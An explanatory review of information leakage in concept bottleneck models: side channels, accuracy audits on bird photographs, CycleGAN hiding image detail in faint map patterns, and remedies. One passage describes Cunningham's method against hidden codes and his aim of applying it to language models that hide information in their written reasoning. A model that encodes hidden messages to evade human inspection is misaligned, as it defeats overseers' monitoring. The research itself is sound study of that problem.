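Suppose that for one photograph the network gives the concept "black wing" a probability ĉ = 0.8 and two lists of numbers, z₁ = (0.9, 0.2) and z₂ = (−0.5, 0.4). The decoder receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62 and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. If an expert confirms that the wing is black, ĉ becomes 1 and the decoder receives (0.9, 0.2). Unlike the value set in an ordinary intervention, these numbers depend on the photograph, because the network computes both lists anew for each one. The decoder can therefore receive different numbers for two birds with identical concept probabilities, and these numbers may encode anything about the image.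 Real models use longer lists, which can encode even more.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by running it in two modes. In default mode, z is computed from the input. In bottleneck mode, z is replaced with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training images, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same prediction. If 600 of 1,000 test images get the same prediction in both modes, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58–62% for this case, but the inequality they cite gives about 56–64%.

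When the output has only two values, a score of 50% could mean almost complete dependence on the side channel, because two unrelated models that each answer "yes" half the time would agree on half the images.

An older measure, the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, divides the information the concepts hold about the output by the information the concepts and the input together hold about it. In the two-bit example it is 0.31/0.81, or 38%. Debot and Marra object that this measures what the concepts contain, whereas a reader wants to know what the decoder uses. A linear decoder might give all its weight to one unnamed number that summarises the concepts. The completeness score would then be perfect, but the weights would not show how any concept affects the output.

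Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. In one, the model predicts whether a celebrity is male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which do not fully determine the answers. In the other, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits, which fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra limited leakage through the concepts by passing only hard concepts to the decoder and keeping the task loss from changing the concept predictions. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in the digit task with a decoder flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts alone.

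They then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. On the digit sums, models with flexible decoders reached high accuracy while barely using the side channel. Models with linear decoders could be accurate only by relying on it completely, because a weighted sum cannot capture which digits produce which total. On the faces, the penalty reduced accuracy very little for at least one design, a linear model that was 84.75% accurate with it and 84.94% without it. That model's largest weights for "young" moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Correcting concepts by hand also improved predictions more in models trained with the penalty.

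Much of the information in side channels is therefore unnecessary, but training only for accuracy does not discourage a model from including it. A paper that reports that a side channel has closed the accuracy gap should also report how often the predictions change without it.

### Accuracy from the wrong concepts

A model without a side channel can also gain accuracy by activating concepts that are wrong for the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study models that select a few concepts for each photograph, and they score them on three quantities. Sparsity is the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive. Precision is the share of active concepts that annotators had marked as present in that photograph. Accuracy is the share of correct outputs. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

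Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy cannot make up for wrong concepts.

Panousis and Marcos used the bird photographs with all 312 original attributes, and a collection of scenes with 102 attributes. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP, the vision-language model, without using attribute labels, while others took them from a predictor trained on those labels. The table shows results with the larger of two CLIP image networks. For each dataset, the models in the first two rows select concepts in the same way, and the third row shows the most accurate model in the comparison.

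| Photographs | Concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained on labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| Birds | CLIP | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Birds | CLIP, most accurate | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| Scenes | Trained on labels | 56.4% | 0.874 | 0.345 | 0.51 |
| Scenes | CLIP | 62.0% | 0.718 | 0.131 | 0.28 |
| Scenes | CLIP, most accurate | 65.1% | 0.557 | 0.104 | 0.23 |

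The most accurate bird model activates about 51 attributes per photograph, and about eight of them are right. Its precision of 0.153 is not much higher than the roughly 0.1 that random selection would achieve, judging from two example birds in the paper, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. The model with the highest Clarity activates about 11 attributes and gets about six right, but it is 5.7 points less accurate.

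The rows with the same selection method only partly support the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability that Panousis and Marcos describe. On the birds, training on labels tripled the precision of the concept predictions, and accuracy rose slightly. On the scenes, precision also rose considerably, but accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

They also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked how likely it was that the model had classified each image correctly. The average answer for each model, which they call trust, correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-values correspond to only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. This measure of trust also doesn't show whether people could tell which images the model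 had classified correctly.

### Where does the accuracy on the birds come from?

The bird photographs are the standard test for these models, so it matters what a high score on them means. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first tested how accurately classifiers could identify the species from the attributes alone. They gave three kinds of classifier the original crowdworkers' marks for each photograph, using the same 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues, but no image. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. Majority-vote labels would not have worked for this test, because they are the same for every photograph of a species and a classifier could simply match each list to its species.

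Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% figure as a rough reference. It is not a strict limit, because the marks contain errors, some describe parts that the photograph doesn't show, and a yes-or-no mark loses gradations that a network might detect. Still, a model that scores twice as high must get much of its information from outside the recorded attributes.

They looked for this information by training a linear probe to identify the species from a finished model's concept scores. With the majority-vote labels, a concept embedding model was 76.9% accurate, but the probe reached only 69.7% from its concept scores. A probe trained on the embeddings instead reached 75.0%, so the embeddings held most of the information missing from the scores. The gap between the model and the probe on its scores was larger with labels for individual photographs, where the model was 67.5% accurate and the probe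 52.2%. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model had smaller gaps, of 3.6 points with majority-vote labels and 1.0 with individual ones.

The concept scores themselves still contained far more information than the attributes would explain. To find out why, Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders that compute each concept score from a single small image patch, using the majority-vote labels and no task loss. They then applied the probe again.

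| What one concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the scores to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by about 29 points, bringing it close to the level the attributes support. Adding the task loss to this encoder raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, a trade-off one would expect from joint training.

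Species information may not explain all of the drop with smaller patches. A small patch can be too small to show the shape of a wing, and the networks that work on patches also differ from the ordinary one in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence about where species information enters, without claiming an exact breakdown. Even the 42.8% doesn't come entirely from the right parts of the bird. The scores for head attributes peaked close to the head 80% of the time, but those for body attributes peaked close to the body only 18% of the time, because the head was often enough to identify the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

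Given these results, the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues' joint model lost on the birds should be read as the accuracy lost by passing information through 112 numbers that training pushed towards the attribute labels. Using only what the names of the attributes describe would probably lose much more. Measured against the crowdworkers' marks, the loss would be about 45 points (82.5% for the end-to-end model against 37.5%), though cleaner marks would reduce it. The bird model with the highest Clarity may also rely on more than the attribute names describe. Its accuracy of 77.5% is about twice what the recorded attributes supported in the audit, although it had 312 attributes to work with instead of 112.

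### Would better concepts remove the cost?

Tapli and colleagues come closest to the view that the trade-off mostly reflects poor concept sets and weak components, which better design can fix. With an ordinary image network, their non-linear bottleneck correctly identified 82.3% of images in the set of 100 everyday classes, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same network without a bottleneck. Training the decoder to imitate that classifier's outputs as well as the correct answers raised its accuracy to 85.5%. With a stronger image network and a different vision-language model for the concept scores, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the unconstrained classifier 96.6%. The gap was much larger for 365 kinds of place, where the ordinary network scored 35.4% with a bottleneck and 47.3% without.

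Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject poor concept sets before training. They compute how strongly each concept matches an image, convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, while 100 equally strong concepts would give the maximum of 4.61 nats. With one vision-language model, the entropy on the everyday classes was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings. But the results depend heavily on the model. With CLIP, the entropy on the bird photographs was 4.42 for Roman-law terms and 4.46 for the real bird attributes, so the test would have ranked the Roman-law terms higher.

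The gap nearly disappeared, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the concept set for the 100 classes had 4,751 entries and its soft scores could carry a lot of information beyond their stated meanings. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to check the models trained by imitation for leakage.

Debot and Marra take the opposite view, arguing that it is often infeasible to design a set of concepts that captures everything relevant, and that a strict bottleneck then inevitably loses accuracy. The formula at the start of this section supports them when the concepts do omit relevant information, since no training method can recover information that the decoder never receives. It also supports part of the other view, because adding a concept can never increase I(X;Y|C). The disagreement is about whether people can name and label enough of the relevant concepts,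 which differs between tasks.

Giving the decoder the true concept values helps distinguish the cases. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings brought the error well below the end-to-end model's 0.441. The findings evidently contain more information about the grade than either network extracted from the X-ray, so a better encoder would help more than a longer list. This task is unusually favourable, though, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. The zeros that Koh and colleagues entered for people without arthritis also make the true values look more informative than a radiologist's reading would be.

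On the birds, even the true attribute values gave only 37.5% accuracy, and Farhadi and colleagues had found a similar limit in 2009. More precise attributes and better labels would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. But people recognise many things by details they have no words for, which is why Kumar and colleagues added comparisons with reference faces to their named attributes. Lengthening the list also causes problems, as with the eight rare knee findings, and nobody can check 4,751 concepts for every photograph. For tasks like these, a strict bottleneck with a list short enough to inspect will probably remain less accurate than an end-to-end model.

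## Does the representation carry only what its labels say?

The previous section's example of two independent bits, where the output is *a* AND *b* and only *a* has a label, showed how a soft code can pass *b* to the decoder as well. To see what this does to training and to corrections, suppose the encoder computes the number labelled *a* as

â = 0.9a + 0.1b

| *a* | *b* | Encoder's value | Rounded value | Correct output |
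|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The rounded value always equals *a*, so concept accuracy is perfect. But a decoder that outputs 1 whenever the unrounded value exceeds 0.95 is also always correct.

Joint training favors this code. Giving a present concept a value of 0.9, or an absent one a value of 0.1, adds 0.15 bit (−log₂ 0.9) to the concept loss. Each occurs in a quarter of cases, so the average increase is 0.076 bit. The code can reduce the task loss from 0.5 bit to zero, so it lowers the total loss unless the weight λ on the concept loss exceeds 6.6. The encoder could then switch to 0.99 and 0.01, which would lower the total loss until λ reached 69. A larger λ shrinks the hidden signal but doesn't rule it out, although training may fail to find a very faint one.

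The leak also makes interventions unreliable. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the model shows 0.9 for *a* and correctly outputs 0. If a user confirms that *a* is present and enters 1.0, the output changes to 1, which is wrong.

### Squeezing 2N digits through N numbers

Cunningham, an AI alignment researcher, produced this kind of leak in a small experiment. An autoencoder had to reproduce strings of 2N random binary digits from an intermediate representation of N numbers. The loss was the squared error of the reproduced digits plus the squared difference between the N numbers and the first N digits, so the second half of the string had no assigned place. The trained encoder set each number close to its assigned digit and encoded the second half in small deviations from those digits.

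Cunningham's remedy, called distilled representations, relies on the hidden part of the code being arbitrary. In the two-bit example, one encoder might use 0.9 for *b* = 0 and 1.0 for *b* = 1, while another does the reverse. Given the same number, their decoders would output the same *a* but opposite values of *b*. Cunningham therefore trained eight autoencoders separately, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder from scratch, pairing it with a randomly chosen decoder for each batch of strings. The new encoder could reduce its loss only with a code that worked the same way in all eight decoders.

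The decoders quickly learned to recover the first N digits, but not most of the hidden information. Their error on the second half was higher than if they had always guessed the same value, which Cunningham finds somewhat strange. Perhaps they still made confident predictions from variations that no longer carried any information. The method also worked when fewer than one string in 50 had assigned values, so people may not need to specify the correct representation for every input.

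This is a very simple test. The autoencoders learned the assigned digits much faster than the hidden ones, and Cunningham notes that stopping training early would have had the same effect, though probably less clearly in more complex settings. Several configurations failed, including some with weak encoders. The method always requires training several autoencoders, and it fails if separately trained networks happen to learn the same hidden code, because the new encoder would then keep it. Cunningham hopes to apply the method to language models that hide information in their written reasoning, but has not tested this.

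### Photographs hidden in maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a much larger hidden signal that nobody had set out to create. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of images without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Training requires the results to look like real maps and photographs, and also requires G(F(x)) to be close to the original photograph x.

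The intermediate map works like a specified representation, because people know what its lines and colours stand for. But it leaves out most of the photograph's detail. Many places with different roofs and trees have the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph.

CycleGAN reconstructed details of aerial photographs that were not visible in the maps it generated from them. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed this area as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

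Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels changed the reconstruction almost as much as adding stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had little effect. Most of the photographic detail was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the shapes a person would see.

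The signal was also hard to locate. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph of a field and found that the generated map changed far beyond the tree's position. They could also make G produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map, and a person inspecting that map could not tell which photograph would result. As a possible remedy, they suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that this information is stored openly instead of hidden in the map.

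### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

In 2021, two papers reported leakage in concept bottleneck models. For one of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models for Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, each with only one of the ten findings. A single finding gives fairly little information about the grade, so such a model should predict it badly. The table shows the grade error for three of the findings, which the paper numbers but doesn't name, and for all ten together.

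| Model | Finding 1 | Finding 7 | Finding 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with true values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With only finding 10 in its representation, the joint model predicted the grade almost as well as with all ten findings, and far better than a decoder given the finding's true value. The unit labeled as finding 10 must therefore have carried a lot of information about the grade beyond the finding itself. The independent models performed about as well as the true-value decoder, and Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

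The sequential models did better than the true-value decoder with nine of the ten findings and equally well with the other, although the paper describes them as similar too. The difference could be harmless, since the encoder's fractional values may be more precise than the radiologists' whole-number grades. It could also be leakage, even though the encoder never learned from the knee grades.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur without joint training. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Without leakage, a sequentially trained model would have been right half the time, but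 it reached 69% accuracy.

The encoder's probabilities still varied slightly from image to image, following the main way the images differed. That dimension alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Cunningham's remedy might not remove this kind of leak, because it only removes what separately trained encoders encode differently. These encoders might vary in similar ways, since the variation comes from the images.

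Mahinpei and colleagues also used meaningless concepts, each of which recorded which side of a random dividing plane an image fell on. They compared decoders that received the hard labels with decoders that received an encoder's probabilities:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard labels | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

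The difference between the columns is leakage. The hard labels carry only the information they name, but many of them together describe the image well enough to predict the output. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are relevant. For example, a model may predict Parkinson's disease well from a unit called "increased tremors" even if tremors and the disease aren't strongly related in the data.

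In another test, the output was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, and the jointly trained model had units for only two of them. These two concepts determine the output only when they agree. Otherwise it depends on the missing concept, so the best possible accuracy from the two alone is 75%. (The paper gives 83%, but its own decoder also reached 75% when given their true values.) The model exceeded 90%. Each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit without leakage would have scored 0.5. Adding an unlabelled third unit did not help, because the model did not reliably encode the missing concept there.

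*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the advantage of soft codes to an insufficient list of concepts or an encoder that cannot express how concepts depend on each other. Suppose a bird in a blurred image is equally likely to have a red wing and a red tail or a black wing and a black tail. An encoder that predicts each attribute separately gives all four a probability of 0.5, and rounding them one by one can produce a red wing with a black tail. The paper's model instead predicts the hard concepts one after another, so that the tail can depend on the wing. For information outside the concept list, it adds a side channel that is also limited to discrete values.

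### Why training doesn't prevent it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing the information needed to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

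Let X be the input, Z the value of a unit and C its concept. The concept loss increases I(Z;C), the information that the unit holds about the concept, but does not limit I(Z;X|C), the information that the unit holds about the input once the concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on I(Z;X|C). For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty reduces to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty therefore pulls the unit towards the same value for all inputs with the same concept value.

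They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. If two inputs still differed by 0.1 on a unit, a decoder using the noisy value to tell them apart would be right only 52% of the time.

To test the penalty, they left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the representation removed, beyond what the named concepts already removed. The table shows the results for images of a robot arm holding objects, where the task is to name the object's shape, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday things.

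| Model | Robot arm: unnamed information | Robot arm: accuracy | CIFAR-10: unnamed information | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

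On the robot arm images, the ordinary bottleneck removed almost as much uncertainty about the unnamed property as the end-to-end model did. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy also depended on leakage. A strong penalty reduced accuracy to 24.9%, close to the 24.2% of a model with hard codes, so the named concepts evidently carry little information about the shape. The ordinary bottleneck's units also held information about the arm's vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task, and even the weak penalty removed all of it.

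The penalty had much less effect on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong version reduced the unnamed information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell by more than three points. On the bird photographs, the unnamed information fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for varied images. Their claim that the penalty creates a true bottleneck therefore holds for the simple rendered scenes but not yet for photographs.

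The models with weak and medium penalties responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In the ordinary bottleneck, replacing many concept values with the true ones could increase the error, presumably because this overwrote leaked information the decoder relied on.

### How to measure leakage

The simplest measurement, shown in the knee table, compares a decoder that receives predicted concepts with one that receives true concepts. If the first decoder is more accurate, the predicted concepts probably carry information beyond their labels. But a poor encoder's mistakes lower the first decoder's accuracy and can hide such a leak.

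Debole and colleagues make this comparison more sensitive by starting with the concepts least relevant to the output. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, then train two linear classifiers on the lowest-ranked ones, one with true values and the other with predicted values. The difference between their F1 scores indicates leakage. For instance, if knowing whether someone is young does not help predict whether a portrait shows a man, a unit labeled "young" should not help either, but it might if it also responded to the name of a basketball team on a shirt.

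Information theory offers a more direct definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

where ĉ is the soft code and c the hard one. In the two-bit example, the rounded value leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty about the output and the unrounded value leaves none, so the leakage is 0.5 bit. This definition can count legitimate information as well. A probability of 0.6 for a bone spur tells the decoder that the finding is doubtful, which is part of what a probability should convey, but rounding discards it.

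A unit may also carry information about a different concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes an earlier group of measures, called impurity, that estimate how much of this information goes beyond what the relationships between the concepts would explain. If wings and tails usually have the same colour, a "black wing" unit should predict black tails to some extent, and impurity counts only the information beyond that.

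Researchers estimate such quantities by training classifiers, so the estimates leave out any information the classifiers fail to extract. Almudévar and colleagues' test also needs labels for the unnamed property, so it finds only leaks that someone has thought to look for. Leakage also depends on the model's design. In a synthetic test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts supported an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequential model reached 95.9% when it passed on unrestricted numbers and 89.5% when it restricted them to between 0 and 1. A measurement therefore applies to one trained model and doesn't show how much the same concepts will leak in another.

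### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

The main remedies act on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard codes | Small variations around a value | Information in the pattern of wrong values | Loses legitimate uncertainty and makes joint training harder |
| Independent training | A decoder that learns to use the encoder's variations | Concepts inferred from the wrong part of the image | The decoder can't adapt to the encoder's mistakes |
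| Information penalty | Variation that the concept doesn't explain | Much of it, on real photographs | Accuracy, plus one more setting to tune |
| More concepts | Some of the incentive to leak | Information about other concepts or irrelevant details | More labels, and more values for people to check |
| Random frozen decoders | Codes that differ between training runs | Codes that the runs share | Several autoencoders, with tests only on binary strings |

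Hard codes are the most direct remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested them on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. A model with soft codes reached high accuracy, and rounding the codes reduced it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. But a hard code can still leak information through its errors. If an encoder gets five of the 112 bird attributes wrong, there are 134 million possible sets of five errors, and joint training might in principle use the choice of set to carry extra information.

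Independent training also prevents this, because the decoder learns only from true values. How much it increases the error depends on how complete the concepts are. Compared with joint training, it added only 0.02 to the knee error with all ten findings, but 0.35 with finding 10 alone. Neither hard codes nor independent training makes the encoder use the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues' experiments with image patches showed that information about the species enters the bird attributes even without a task loss.

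A longer concept list reduces the pressure to leak, because undeclared information improves the decoder's predictions less. It doesn't remove leakage altogether. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with three concepts, each unit still carried some information about the other two when all three had labels. For a task where the concepts nearly determine the output, independent training with hard codes is probably the best choice, as it loses little accuracy and needs no extra machinery. For other tasks, every remedy that works will reduce accuracy, because it removes information that the model was using.

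### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) instead treats this loss of accuracy as a reason to allow leakage. Concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper also argues that the usual objection, that leakage makes a model less interpretable, is unfalsifiable unless critics define "interpretable".

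It proposes that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the representation retains all the information about the output that the concepts lack. Localisation means the information about each concept is in the part that an intervention changes, so correcting the concept leaves the additional information intact. The two-bit code at the start of this section fails the second condition, because entering a new value for *a* overwrites *b*.

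Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to encourage benign leakage. It measures the task error after all concepts are set to their true values. The main test used bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compared an independently trained bottleneck with a model that had 500 unlabelled units next to the 22 concepts and was trained with the added loss.

| | With 500 unlabelled units | Independent bottleneck |
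|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with the unlabelled units also gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights in the two decoders. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks with different random starting weights. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the model with the unlabelled units shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent bottleneck does.

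These results are good evidence that a model can use undeclared information and still respond well to corrections. They are weaker evidence about the leakage described above, because the extra information had a side channel of 500 units, so the 22 concept values may have contained little besides their stated meanings. The comparison of weights also leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. Five active units with weights of 2 add 10 to a species' score, while 500 active units with weights of 0.05 add 25.

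One can test whether a model has lost interpretability by holding the concept values fixed and checking whether the output still changes with the image, or by showing people the values and asking them to predict the output. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is a test of the first kind. A model that depends heavily on 500 unlabelled units would probably score badly on it.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't account for the correct answer, and will often get it wrong, but its concept values fully account for the answer it gives. That matters to someone who has to establish that nothing outside the list influenced a decision. For a user who mainly wants accurate predictions that improve with corrections, the defence is convincing, and a partial explanation may well be enough.

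### Corrections that make the output worse

The added loss covers only the case in which every concept has been corrected, but a doctor or birdwatcher will usually correct just a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some concepts are corrected and others are not.

Correcting a value in the representation can make the output worse. Suppose an encoder underestimates joint space narrowing by one point whenever a knee X-ray is blurred, and the decoder gives narrowing a weight of 0.6. A side channel signals the blur, and the decoder has learned to add 0.6 to the grade when it is present, which cancels the encoder's error. If a radiologist now corrects the narrowing, the grade rises by 0.6, but the decoder still adds its compensation, so the grade becomes 0.6 too high.

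Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Squared error can grow without limit only if the outputs can too, so the theorem shows that harm is possible but doesn't show that it is large in typical models. The theorem also contradicts the earlier paper less than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, whose effect also depends on how the decoder responds.

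To measure how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 bird attributes each and trained three models with a side channel for each list. They then replaced the predicted values with true ones, one attribute at a time, in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average task loss rose above its starting level at any point.

The first model had no added loss, and the second had Espinosa Zarlenga's loss for fully corrected concepts. The third had that loss and a new one that penalises any single correction that makes the output worse. The new loss was calculated on randomly chosen steps during training.

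| | No added loss | Loss for full correction | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task loss after all corrections | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | Not compared here |
| Largest average increase along the way | Not compared here | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful point | Not compared here | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The loss for full correction made correcting every attribute slightly helpful on average instead of harmful, but most correction orders still passed through a harmful point. Adding the second loss cut the largest increase by about 93% and made roughly half of the orders harmless. Both versions predicted the attributes a little less accurately than the model with no added loss, with squared errors of 0.156 and 0.146 compared with 0.141. Harm was more common and larger when the attributes explained less of the species information, which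 is when designers are most tempted to add a side channel.

The 91.2% includes every increase in the average loss, however slight, and the typical increases were tiny, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. But an average over many photographs can hide corrections that turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird. Verghese and colleagues also corrected attributes in random order, whereas a person would choose which ones to check. A designer who wants experts to correct a model with a side channel should therefore test it on the few corrections those experts are likely to make, and count the individual cases that get worse.

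## Can ordinary language be the intermediate representation?

The knee model can report only its ten findings, whereas an encoder that writes a paragraph can mention anything words can express, including things nobody listed beforehand. People then specify that the representation is in ordinary language, but not which variables it contains. The system that described photographs in words, and whose descriptions people checked for missed and invented objects, was an early design of this kind.

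This freedom makes errors harder to define. A radiologist's label gives the correct value for "bone spur", but a sentence like "the student is careless with signs" usually has no such label, so training scores only the decoder's output. Text can also carry far more information than a short list of findings. With only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word texts. Text is a hard code, but that alone does little to prevent leakage when the code can carry this much information.

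### Summarising what a student knows

In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), Berthon and van der Schaar use text to record what a student knows. One language model reads the student's past answers and writes a summary. A second predicts from this summary whether the student will get further questions right:

S = g(H) and p = f(q, S)

Here H is the history of questions and answers, S the summary, q a new question, and p the probability of a correct answer. The decoder f receives the new question and the summary, but no other information about the student. Older methods either give the student a score for each skill (cognitive diagnosis) or predict the next answers, often through unnamed numbers (knowledge tracing). Neither gives a teacher a sentence such as "forgets to carry when adding".

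A language model can predict a student's answers accurately from a good summary of the student. When Berthon and van der Schaar gave GPT-4o the true description of simulated students, it predicted 98% of their answers correctly. Writing the summary from a student's answers is harder. Three language models each summarised 50 answers from a simulated student with several misconceptions. All three identified the skills the student had mastered, but two missed every misconception and the third found only one.

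Training the encoder runs into the problem of hard codes, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. Berthon and van der Schaar therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished summary. Suppose the encoder writes four summaries of the same student, and from them the decoder correctly predicts 12, 14, 16 and 18 of 20 new answers. The rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.112. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the word choices in the last two summaries more likely and those in the first two less likely. The decoder doesn't need reinforcement learning, because the data contain the correct answer to its yes-or-no question.

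The researchers tested the design on 2,000 simulated arithmetic students and on two datasets of real answers, Eedi (623 students) and XES3G5M (996 students). They kept only single sessions from the real datasets, so that each student's knowledge would hardly change within a history. The table compares the language bottleneck with three of their 14 baselines. AUC is missing for GPT-5 because computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

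| Model | Simulated: accuracy | Eedi: accuracy | Eedi: AUC | XES3G5M: accuracy | XES3G5M: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKT (knowledge tracing) | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| KaNCD (cognitive diagnosis) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| NeuralCDM (cognitive diagnosis) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 with the full history | 0.87 | 0.71 | – | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-5 as encoder and decoder | 0.87 | 0.68 | – | 0.76 | – |
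| GPT-5 encoder, trained decoder | – | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

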